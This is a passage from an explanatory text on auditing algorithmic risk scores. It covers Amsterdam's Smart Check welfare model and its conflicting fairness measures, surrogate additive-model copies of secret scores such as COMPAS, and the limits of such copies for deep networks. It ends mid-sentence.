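Smart Check was meant to replace caseworkers in the first screening of applications. It used 15 features, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three steps after an application was flagged. One employee checked whether it was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. A flag therefore did not mean a rejection, but an investigation is itself a burden. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime.

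The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of how the journalists tested the system, identifies two problems with these data. The first is that the labels were open to interpretation, as the city admitted. If caseworkers had judged foreigners more harshly, the model could learn that bias.

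The second is that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. An EBM's scores reflect how common the outcome is in its training data. If the score is a probability and the training cases differed from ordinary ones only in how common the label was, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have a real probability of about 9%. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. The odds of the label were about 1 to 1 in the training data but only 0.075 to 1 in ordinary practice, so the applicant's real odds would be about 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096 to 1. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

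This estimate is rough because 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share with a real problem. But it shows how a large error can go unnoticed in a readable model. Only the constant would need to change, by −2.6, so none of the curves would look wrong.

### Four measures of fairness

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. One can judge whether such a model is fair by comparing its results for different groups, but there are many results to choose from. Lighthouse Reports published these four for applicants without and with Dutch citizenship. "Innocent" here means the application did not warrant an investigation.

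| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many people in the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | How many of the people it flags are innocent? | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | How many people in the group are both innocent and flagged? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | How many of the group's innocent people does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |

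Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate, meaning that flags against them were more often wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate measures the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because it requires checking only the people the model flags. The false positive rate also requires finding out how many of the people the model did not flag were innocent.

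All four measures depend on the experts' judgements. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, and the experts considered 177 of these innocent and 354 worth investigating. If the experts were wrong about 50 of the 354, the false discovery rate would actually be 43% instead of 33%, and the model would have been harder on non-Dutch applicants on every measure.

### Why the measures conflict

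We can also calculate from the table what share of each group was innocent. Of all non-Dutch applicants, 17.68% were innocent and flagged, and these were 43.88% of the innocent ones, so 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3% of the group was innocent. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 53.0%. According to the labels, then, about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones warranted investigation. These rates are so far above 7% that the cases cannot have been typical of ordinary practice.

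The four measures are connected by a formula:

false positive rate = share flagged × false discovery rate / share innocent

The top of the fraction is the false positive share. If two groups have the same share flagged and the same false discovery rate, they must also have the same false positive share. If innocent people make up a smaller share of one group, the model must then flag a larger proportion of that group's innocent people, unless it never flags an innocent person in either group.

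Suppose the city had altered the model so that its results for non-Dutch applicants matched those for Dutch applicants on the first three measures. It would flag 34.58% of each group, 39.60% of those flags would be wrong, and the false positive share would be 13.70% in both groups. This would meet the city's chosen definition of fairness, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have a 34.0% chance of being flagged (13.70 / 40.3), compared with 25.9% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

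In the example, all four gaps are smaller than they were in the first model, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. It is, however, mathematically impossible to close all four gaps at once. The example also shows a possible drawback of equality, because the altered model would do barely better for non-Dutch applicants than flagging them at random, which would be wrong 40.3% of the time.

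### The correction and the pilot

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data so that some cases counted more than others. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases.

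Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label. If the 40 count for 1.25 each and the 60 for 0.83 each, both groups have a weighted total of 50. Among applicants without the label, the 60 Western ones count for 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western ones for 1.25, so those totals are also 50. The city's actual weights were different. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so a feature that was useful only as a proxy for nationality gets a flatter curve. Nationality therefore affects the model's training, though it is not one of the features.

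In tests, reweighting made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model was also more likely to flag innocent full-time parents than other innocent people. Reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not looked for.

The city then used the reweighted model to score nearly 1,600 real applications. This ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and find more problems per investigation. Instead, investigations increased, and the share that found a problem barely changed.

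The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The first model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

The strength of the evidence behind the 22% gap depends on how many people were wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the figures were 20% and 24.4%, the chance would be about one in thirty. The pilot showed that the city could not promise equal treatment, though it may have been too small to establish a lasting bias against women.

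Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. It finds the reversal harder to explain. The correction may have suited the past cases but overshot with the new applicants, whose circumstances were different. That could explain the reversal for nationality but not for gender, which the city had not tried to correct for.

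### What the readable form contributed

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*, Amsterdam's guide for developers, describes understandability as "often key for preventing discriminating effects by algorithms", but the city's experience with Smart Check only partly supports this.

The readable design did help people discuss the model and examine single cases. The city could list all 15 features in terms that laypeople understood. It presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Because the council objected, the city used fewer features and left out age. The journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. A caseworker could have told a flagged applicant which facts had raised their score.

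None of this could show whether the model treated groups equally. Suppose one curve adds half a point for people who have had three or more addresses. Whether this harms migrants depends on how many migrants have had that many addresses and how many of those have something wrong with their applications, and a shape function contains neither fact. To calculate a group's error rate, a city has to collect data on which real people belong to the group and how their cases turned out.

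The reweighted model looked fair in the tests but not in the pilot, even though its shape functions were the same in both. Someone who studied only the graphs of those functions could not have detected the difference.

The graphs might still have helped an auditor find the cause. By comparing the curves before and after reweighting, the auditor could see which features' curves had changed most, and so which features had probably been acting as proxies for nationality. This would be much harder with a black-box model. But the auditor would first need the error rates to know there was a problem.

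### Auditing by remote test

Outsiders rarely get to test such systems on real decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies use. Some public bodies have not tested their own systems for bias either. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

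Amsterdam was far more open. When the journalists made a public records request in early 2023, the city promptly handed over code, documents and several versions of the model. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists could not calculate error rates.

To get around this, they agreed that the journalists would write tests, officials would run them on the real data, and the city would return only totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this was the first such arrangement the organisation knew of. The totals were the numbers of people in each group whom the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over. The city provided them for eight ways of grouping applicants, including by gender, citizenship and parenthood, in the training, test and pilot data, and for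 the model before and after reweighting. From these totals, the journalists could calculate all four measures of fairness, and they found the bias against parents. The city later said that its own analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

The most obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the city could have returned false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and its results largely matched the city's internal reports. An auditor can also catch careless mistakes, though not a careful forgery, by checking that the figures for men and women add up to the same totals as those for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

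The city could not fully reproduce its own results. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test cases, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but an auditor with the records could have looked for the cause.

Totals also reveal disparities only between the groups that someone chose to compare. For example, the model might screen equal numbers of Dutch women, Dutch men, non-Dutch women and non-Dutch men. If it wrongly flagged 20% of non-Dutch women, 20% of Dutch men and nobody else, the rate would be 10% for women, men, Dutch people and non-Dutch people. The totals for gender and for citizenship would look fair. An auditor would have to request totals for each combination of gender and citizenship to see the disparity. With more characteristics, the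 groups soon become so small that their totals are unreliable or might identify someone.

Even so, remote tests revealed far more than the public register did. The city last updated its register entry in September 2025, almost two years after it ended the project. The entry lists the system as "out of use" but still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications deserve investigation, and as treating most groups more equally, which is what the city expected before the pilot.

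### Was it worth trying?

The people who built Smart Check did not think the pilot proved the idea wrong. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months of testing, although he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, on a system it hoped would save €2.4 million a year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because he would have found it very hard to defend a biased algorithm.

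Critics had objected to the system's purpose as well as its errors. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council asked the city to stop because it considered the system disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. He would rather the city used an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

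Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) cites Smart Check in arguing for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It argues that statistics can raise a suspicion of discrimination but cannot prove that there is none. De Koning faced much the same difficulty. Amnesty also points out that simple, easily audited systems can discriminate too, which the Dutch experience confirms. A ban has some official support in the Netherlands, where a state commission has urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

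Amnesty International suggests selecting people at random instead. Everyone would then have the same chance of being investigated, so the share flagged and the false positive rate would be equal across groups. The other two measures would still differ between groups whose true rates differ. Random selection would also waste most investigations. If 7% of applications deserve one, 93% of the people selected would be innocent.

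Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers instead of using a lottery or a better model. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the city was also choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

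## Can an additive copy reveal how a secret model works?

Amsterdam gave the journalists its model, but companies that sell risk scores often keep theirs secret. An auditor may then have only a table of past cases, with some facts about each person, their score and what happened to them later. The auditor can use this table to train a surrogate model, a readable model that imitates the secret one. If the surrogate is a GAM, each of its curves estimates how the secret score depends on one feature. An auditor should trust these estimates only if the surrogate has high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the original scores.

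*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for auditors who cannot send new cases to the secret model. The auditor trains a surrogate, or copy, on the model's scores and a second GAM on the actual outcomes. Comparing the two shows where the scores depart from the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

### How the comparison works

Suppose an auditor has records of a bank's past loans, including the bank's secret score for each borrower.

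1. The auditor puts the scores on the scale of log-odds. Some scores need stretching first. A Chicago police score, for example, was almost unrelated to risk below 350 and then rose steeply with it. The auditor fits a rising curve that converts each score into the log-odds of default among people with about that score.
2. The auditor trains a GAM to imitate the converted scores, by minimising the average squared difference. Protected features such as race are included even if the bank does not use them.
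3. The auditor trains a second GAM of the same type, on the same people and features, to predict who really defaulted. This is the outcome model.
4. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve from the copy's. A positive difference at some value means that the bank's scores assign more risk to it than the outcomes justify.

Both curves are uncertain, so the auditor also needs a band around the difference. Tan and colleagues train the two models on the same repeated random splits of the data and calculate:

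variance of the difference = variance of the copy's curve + variance of the outcome curve − 2 × their covariance

The last term matters because both curves are estimated from the same borrowers. Suppose the copy adds 0.70 for a short credit record and the outcome model adds 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.10. If the errors were independent, the 95% band for the difference of 0.25 would run from −0.03 to 0.53, so the difference could be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.45 and excludes zero. These bands are pointwise, like those for single curves.

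### Two tests with known answers

Tan and colleagues first tried the copy on a score whose formula was public. The score estimates whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon, and gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The copy used 40 features from 126,457 stops in 2012. It recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a coefficient of zero. A linear model also copied the score perfectly. The test was easy because the score was a simple sum and the data included every feature in it.

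The Chicago score, a harder case, estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The formula was secret, but the police had said which eight of the 16 features in their published data it used. The copy relied on those eight and made almost no use of the others, including race and sex. The other eight were useful in the outcome model, so the copy's curves for them were not flat simply because those features lacked information.

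The GAM copy of the Chicago score had a typical error of 16.5 points on a scale of 0 to 500, even with pairwise terms, compared with 14.0 for a random forest. The score therefore probably contains interactions that the GAM could not represent.

In a copy, as in any other GAM, the curve for a proxy such as postcode can absorb a racial difference and leave the curve for race flat. A flat curve for race therefore does not rule out that the secret model is racially biased through other features, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it would.

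### COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica collected the Broward County data and reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Chang and colleagues compared GAMs on this data, and Tan and colleagues applied their method to the same 6,172 defendants.

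| Feature | The copy of COMPAS compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | The two agree over most of the range |
| Age 18–19 | The copy shows low risk, but the outcomes show the highest risk of any age |
| Age 20–70 | The two agree |
| Age over 70 | The two disagree |
| Race | The copy shows more risk for Black defendants, and less for white defendants, than the outcomes justify |
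| Gender | The copy shows more risk for women, and less for men, than the outcomes justify |

Some of these findings rest on few people. Of the defendants, 19% were women, about 3% were aged 18 to 20, and only 0.5%, or about 31, were over 70. In an earlier version of the study, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues found too little evidence of a disagreement for defendants over 70.

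The outcomes may be biased too. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the records overstate how often Black defendants reoffend. The scores would then exaggerate their risk more than the comparison suggests.

The method does not explain why the curves differ. Tan and colleagues suggest that they differ for the youngest defendants because COMPAS may handle interactions poorly. In their own models, the effect of being very young depended strongly on gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay in jail. A score without such interactions could lower the estimated risk for some teenagers only by lowering it for all.

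Tan and colleagues also studied loans that Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than in later years. The copy of Lending Club's score showed the same pattern but much more weakly, perhaps because the company was slow to update its model. The copy also made almost no use of income, although income predicted default. They suspect that Lending Club ignored income because borrowers reported it themselves and could easily lie.

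### When the auditor's data are incomplete

The COMPAS questionnaire asks about many things missing from ProPublica's data, such as drug use and work. Tan and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. If a defendant has a drug problem that raises both her COMPAS score and her real risk, but the auditor's data don't include drug use, the copy will underestimate her score and the outcome model will underestimate her risk. Across many people, the two models' errors will then be correlated.

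For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that important features were missing. For the other three scores, the correlation was close to zero. But the test detects only features that affect the score and help to predict the outcome. It would not reveal that a secret model penalises people for something unrelated to their risk, which an auditor would especially want to know.

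The copy's fidelity points to the same gap. On COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, the copy's typical error was 2.0 points, and neither a linear model nor a random forest did better. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the copy explains only about half of their variation. More data of the same kind would barely help, since training on 3,000 more people reduced the error only to 1.98.

When a copy has low fidelity, its curves don't reliably describe the formula. Suppose a secret score ignores race but adds 0.8 to the log-odds for people without a job, and the auditor has no data on employment. If 50% of Black defendants and 25% of otherwise similar white defendants are unemployed, the copy will show a racial gap of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in log-odds, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the score uses race.

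The outcome model offers some protection. If unemployment really adds 0.8 to the log-odds of reoffending, the outcome model will also show a racial gap of about 0.2, and subtraction will remove it. If it really adds only 0.4, the outcome model's gap will be about 0.1, and subtraction will leave a difference of 0.1. The scores would then overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones because they put too much weight on unemployment, which the auditor cannot see.

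The COMPAS result is therefore some evidence that the scores and the recorded outcomes differ by race among defendants with similar records, but it is not evidence that the formula uses race. Even the size of the difference depends on the type of GAM, since equally accurate GAMs of these outcomes give different estimates for race.

### Finding the age curve another way

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) think a GAM was probably the right kind of model for COMPAS. But in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, they call both Tan and colleagues' analysis and ProPublica's "not valid" because so many inputs were missing. ProPublica's data omit all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. If age is correlated with the missing answers, the copy's age curve will include some of their effect.

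Rudin and colleagues instead looked for people whose missing answers should not affect their scores. According to the company's guide for users, the score is a sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. At each age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age who has nothing else that adds risk. If we plot scores against age, the bottom edge of the points is then the curve for age, even when other inputs are unknown.

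This edge was bent, although the guide implied that it would be a straight line. Each extra year lowered the underlying score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The estimate is based on 100 people and assumes that someone with no added risk exists at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this assumption only for the inputs they had.

The bent line also casts doubt on an earlier finding. If the line holds for the very young, COMPAS treats youth as a risk at 18 and 19 too. The low risk that Tan and colleagues' copy showed at those ages may then come from missing answers, for instance if teenagers reported fewer problems with drugs.

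Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

However, a small change in average error can hide a meaningful gap. If half of the defendants received an extra 0.22 points because of their race, and race were unrelated to the other features, including race would reduce the linear model's error by about as much as it did here. For a defendant under 33, 0.22 points is equivalent to being four years younger. The test therefore does not rule out a nontrivial gap between races. This calculation does not show that COMPAS uses race, because missing answers could also produce such a gap.

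A better way to express this uncertainty is to report the range of a feature's importance across all good models, as in the earlier lending example. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) propose this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measuring a feature's importance by how much a model's error grows when its values are scrambled. Their method, applied to copies of COMPAS, gives a range for how much the score might rely on race.

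### The replies

ProPublica had fitted a logistic regression to the scores. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and reoffending. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, which owns COMPAS and now trades as equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias. Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica divided age into three broad bands. Race is correlated with age in these data, so a poor age term can make race look more important than it is.

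The files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years also contain an important mistake, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). The mistake may affect any outcome model trained on those files.

Northpointe replied to Rudin and colleagues in the same journal. Their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), quotes the company as saying that its guide gave a "clearly informal description" of the score and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. This suggests that the age curve may indeed be nonlinear. It also shows that reconstructing a secret model from the owner's documents is risky, since the owner can later say that they were never meant to be exact.

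Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin's team switched to arrests, the score's relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer. Their original finding that criminal history mattered little may therefore have been partly due to counting charges.

Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed. Critics often said that it used 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 questions assess people's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the score for violent crime. Both counts could be right, because COMPAS combines groups of answers into subscales, and the company may count each subscale as one input.

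Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who also replied, argued that simple models do not necessarily make bias easier to find. In her examples, researchers used basic statistics on how a system treated different groups to uncover serious unfairness, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. Rudin and colleagues replied that a readable formula has other benefits, such as helping people notice a typing error in their own record. They added that ProPublica might never have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history.

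### Copies that auditors can test

An auditor who knows all the inputs and can send the model new cases is in a much better position. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models and left eight others unchanged. A nearly additive copy with 42 terms explained an average of 95.9% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with about half for COMPAS. The share was highest for logistic regression (98.8%) and lowest for neural networks (92.5%).

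Even a copy with a fidelity of about 95.9% can still have serious errors. The copy's log-odds were off by 0.19 on average, enough to turn a risk of 20% into 23%. One kind of planted flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a small group, in one case about 6% of patients. If the log-odds have a variance of 2, a copy that missed this flaw entirely would lose only about three percentage points of fidelity. Auditors should therefore measure fidelity within groups as well as overall.

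Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, query the models and write its own copies. These explained 97.6% of the variation but had a median of 128 terms, too many for a person to take in easily. The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a simple script found all 24. The people who wrote the script knew what kinds of flaw to look for, and the language model's instructions named them, so neither result shows how well an auditor would find an unexpected problem.

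The language model also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small steps in tree-based models. About 15% of the 1,089 were not found in the model. Because the auditor could query the model, a program could check all 1,089 reports without patient outcomes. An auditor with only a table of old COMPAS scores cannot check reports this way.

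Queries can be expensive or limited, and a copy trained on too few may not accurately show how the original treats different groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested this with a copy of a secret text classifier. The copy's accuracy gap between groups matched the original's only after roughly 500 to 750 queries, so the researchers did not base their audit on the copy.

Sometimes an auditor has the model but no data. In *GAM Forest Explanation*, Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues consider a certification body that receives a forest of decision trees without its training data, perhaps for privacy reasons. Their program reads the values at which the trees split each feature, generates artificial cases around those values and trains a GAM on the forest's answers. Because the program draws each feature separately, some of the artificial people may have impossible combinations of features, and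 high fidelity on these cases does not guarantee the same on real applicants.

Companies may also want to publish a copy of their own model. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) describes a service that rates organisations' computer security by a secret formula. Customers want to know how much each repair would raise their rating, but exact answers to many such questions would reveal too much of the formula, so the paper proposes a surrogate model that predicts the answers. It warns that good average accuracy is not enough and that users need to know where the predictions are unreliable. In an audit, the audited party might also choose a copy that makes the original look better than it is, so the auditor should build the copy. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) supports this precaution, arguing that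 those who provide explanations have enough freedom to make them almost impossible to contest.

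## How far does the method reach into deep networks?

Hospitals can use deep neural networks to read scans, and developers are testing language models that judge whole loan or job applications. An additive copy of such a network may be inaccurate, because the network's output can depend mainly on combinations of inputs. The copy may also be hard to interpret, because an input can be something like a single pixel, whose effect means nothing to a reader.

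### Effects that no single curve can show

Suppose a fraud check compares an applicant's yes-or-no answer with her employer's and outputs 1 if they differ. Half of the applicants say yes, half of the employers say yes, and the two answers are independent.

| | Employer says no | Employer says yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant says no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Applicant says yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
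| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average output is 0.5 whatever the applicant or the employer says, so both main effects are flat. A GAM without pairwise terms predicts 0.5 for everyone and explains none of the variation, even though the rule is simple and deterministic. By contrast, in the earlier example, where a model added one point for people with both irregular income and high debt, the two single-feature graphs explain two-thirds of the variation.

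A pairwise map reproduces the fraud check exactly. But suppose there are three answers and the output is 1 if an odd number are yes. Then all three pairwise maps are flat too, and a GAM with pairwise terms explains none of the variation in the output.

GAMs do well on data about loans or patients because the effect of one feature in such data rarely depends on the values of the others. In images it often does. Even detecting an edge requires comparing neighbouring pixels to see where they differ, and separate curves for each pixel cannot express that comparison.

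Adding terms for combinations of features soon becomes impractical. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, which make about 1.26 billion pairs and 21 trillion triples. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) say in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* that this growth is why additive neural networks usually stop at one or two features per term. Their own method starts with a few terms instead of listing every possible one. It repeatedly proposes a change, such as extending a pair to a triple, and accepts or rejects it at random, with a higher chance of acceptance if the change improves the fit. They report that this finds the important higher-order terms in artificial data. The method saves computing time, but an auditor would still have to make sense of a function of three features.

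### Inputs that mean nothing on their own

Even if a GAM could imitate an image network, its graphs would be useless. A graph might show that the risk of cancer rises with the brightness of the pixel in row 100, column 80, but if the patient lies two centimetres further to the left, that pixel shows a rib instead of lung tissue. Text has the same problem. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an auditor would learn nothing about how the model treats applicants from a graph for the token "not".

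Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GAMs are interpretable only if their features are. They tested neural additive models on tabular data and left images and text to future work.

### Copying only the simple part of a network

The functional ANOVA applies to a trained network as it does to any other function, so an auditor can estimate only the low-order effects, those of one or two features, and measure how much of the network's behaviour they miss. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) do this in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* using only the network's outputs. They run the network on many rows of data and fit a weighted sum of fixed one-feature curves and two-feature maps to its outputs. They keep single-feature effects out of the maps, as purification does.

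If each feature gets M basic curves, a copy with d features and all their pairs has this many weights:

1 + dM + (d(d − 1)/2) × M²

With 20 features and five curves per feature, a model with single-feature and pairwise effects has 4,851 terms. With 81 features it has 81,406, far more than the 21,263 rows in the one dataset of that width that Ferrere and colleagues used. For that dataset, they kept only single-feature effects.

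The table gives the fidelity of their copies, measured as the share of variation in the original model's output that the copy explains.

| Dataset | Features | Copy of a neural network | Copy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 8 | 0.91 (with pairs) | 0.92 (with pairs) |
| Californian house prices | 8 | 0.88 (single features) | 0.86 (with pairs) |
| Census income | 14 | 0.94 (single features) | 0.91 (single features) |
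| Stability of an electrical grid | 12 | 0.95 (with pairs) | 0.89 (with pairs) |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.99 (with pairs) | 0.85 (with pairs) |
| Superconductors | 81 | 0.89 (single features) | 0.86 (single features) |

Low-order effects therefore account for most of what these networks do. Some of the remainder comes from the method's own errors rather than from complex interactions. On the house prices, a copy of a neural additive model, which has no interactions, reached only 0.94, and a copy of an EBM, which has no interactions beyond pairs, reached 0.89. Ferrere and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and leave analysis of its statistical error to later work.

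As with the copies of the stroke models, individual errors can still be large. If a credit network's log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.5, a copy with a fidelity of 0.91 would typically be off by 0.45, enough to change a risk of 20% to 28%.

The theory also assumes that every combination of feature values can occur. Real data can break this assumption, since a 20-year-old, for example, cannot have spent 15 years in the same job. The networks in the table all used 81 features or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about a network that takes 50,176 pixels as input.

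An auditor who suspects that one feature interacts with others can use the more targeted method in *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026), which fits GAMs to the slopes of a black-box model instead of its predictions. For a credit model, the auditor would divide debt into intervals and calculate how much each applicant's score would change if their debt rose from the lower end of their interval to the upper end. If debt did not interact with other features, this change would be the same for everyone in the interval, so any variation must come from interactions. A GAM that predicts the change from the applicants' other features therefore shows which features alter the effect of debt, and how.

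In the fraud check, the slope for the applicant's answer is +1 when the employer says no and −1 when the employer says yes. A GAM of the slopes would fit this perfectly, whereas a GAM of the outputs showed no effect. A GAM of the slopes would still fail on the odd-number rule, because the slope then depends on two other answers jointly. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how well the GAM fits the slopes, since a poor fit is a sign of higher-order interactions. They also found that the method has difficulty with strongly correlated features.

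### Building the network additively

A developer can instead restrict the network before training it. A neural additive model, which has a separate network for each feature, cannot learn the fraud check, however much data it is trained on. With pairwise terms, it could learn the fraud check but not the odd-number rule.

The transformer, the standard design for language models, has almost the opposite limitation. An additive rule for text would give each token a fixed score and add up the scores, so a text containing the word "late" twice would get that word's score twice. The 2024 paper *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that the transformers it analyses cannot represent such a rule, even with many layers. A transformer combines tokens by a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. If a text consists of one token repeated, the average is the same for two copies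 as for ten, while the additive score grows with each copy. A token-by-token GAM therefore cannot match such a network on every text, however long an auditor trains the GAM.

A model can also be additive in some regions and not in others. For example, the conditional model from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* has separate curves for working days and days off. For the fraud check, it needs only two curves for the applicant's answer, one rising and one falling. To find the conditions, the method first trains a black-box model, which could be a deep network, and searches for regions where that model is nearly additive. It then fits new curves to the data and no longer uses the black box. The new curves replace the network, so they do not show how the network reaches its decisions.

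By default, each curve can depend on at most two conditions. The odd-number rule would fit within this limit, but the search would probably miss it because the program adds one condition at a time and stops if that condition does not make the feature's effect more uniform. With the odd-number rule, splitting on the second answer alone leaves the effect of the first as mixed as before, and the effect becomes more uniform only after splitting on both conditions.

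The conditional model also has to approximate interactions that change gradually. In an artificial test where the effects of two features multiplied smoothly, a plain GAM explained 53.1% of the variation, the conditional model 95.8%, and a GAM with pairwise terms 97.2%. On real tabular datasets where XGBoost beat the plain GAM, the conditional model closed a median of 37% of the gap when predicting amounts and 31% when predicting categories, using about eight extra curves.

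These curves can hide a change in the prediction. In the bike rental model, moving the hour from 6 to 7 also switches temperature and year to different curves, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the height of the hour curve does not include. A dotted line marks where the switch happens, but a reader has to look up the size of the jump.

### Lung nodules instead of pixels

The third approach leaves the network as it is and changes the features of the copy. Sybil is a deep network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image. Its developers used more than 28,000 scans. Later studies confirmed its accuracy in several populations but did not show what it bases its estimates on. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Auditing Sybil*, using an additive model whose features are lung nodules,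 the small lumps that radiologists look for.

For each scan, they approximate Sybil's log-odds like this:

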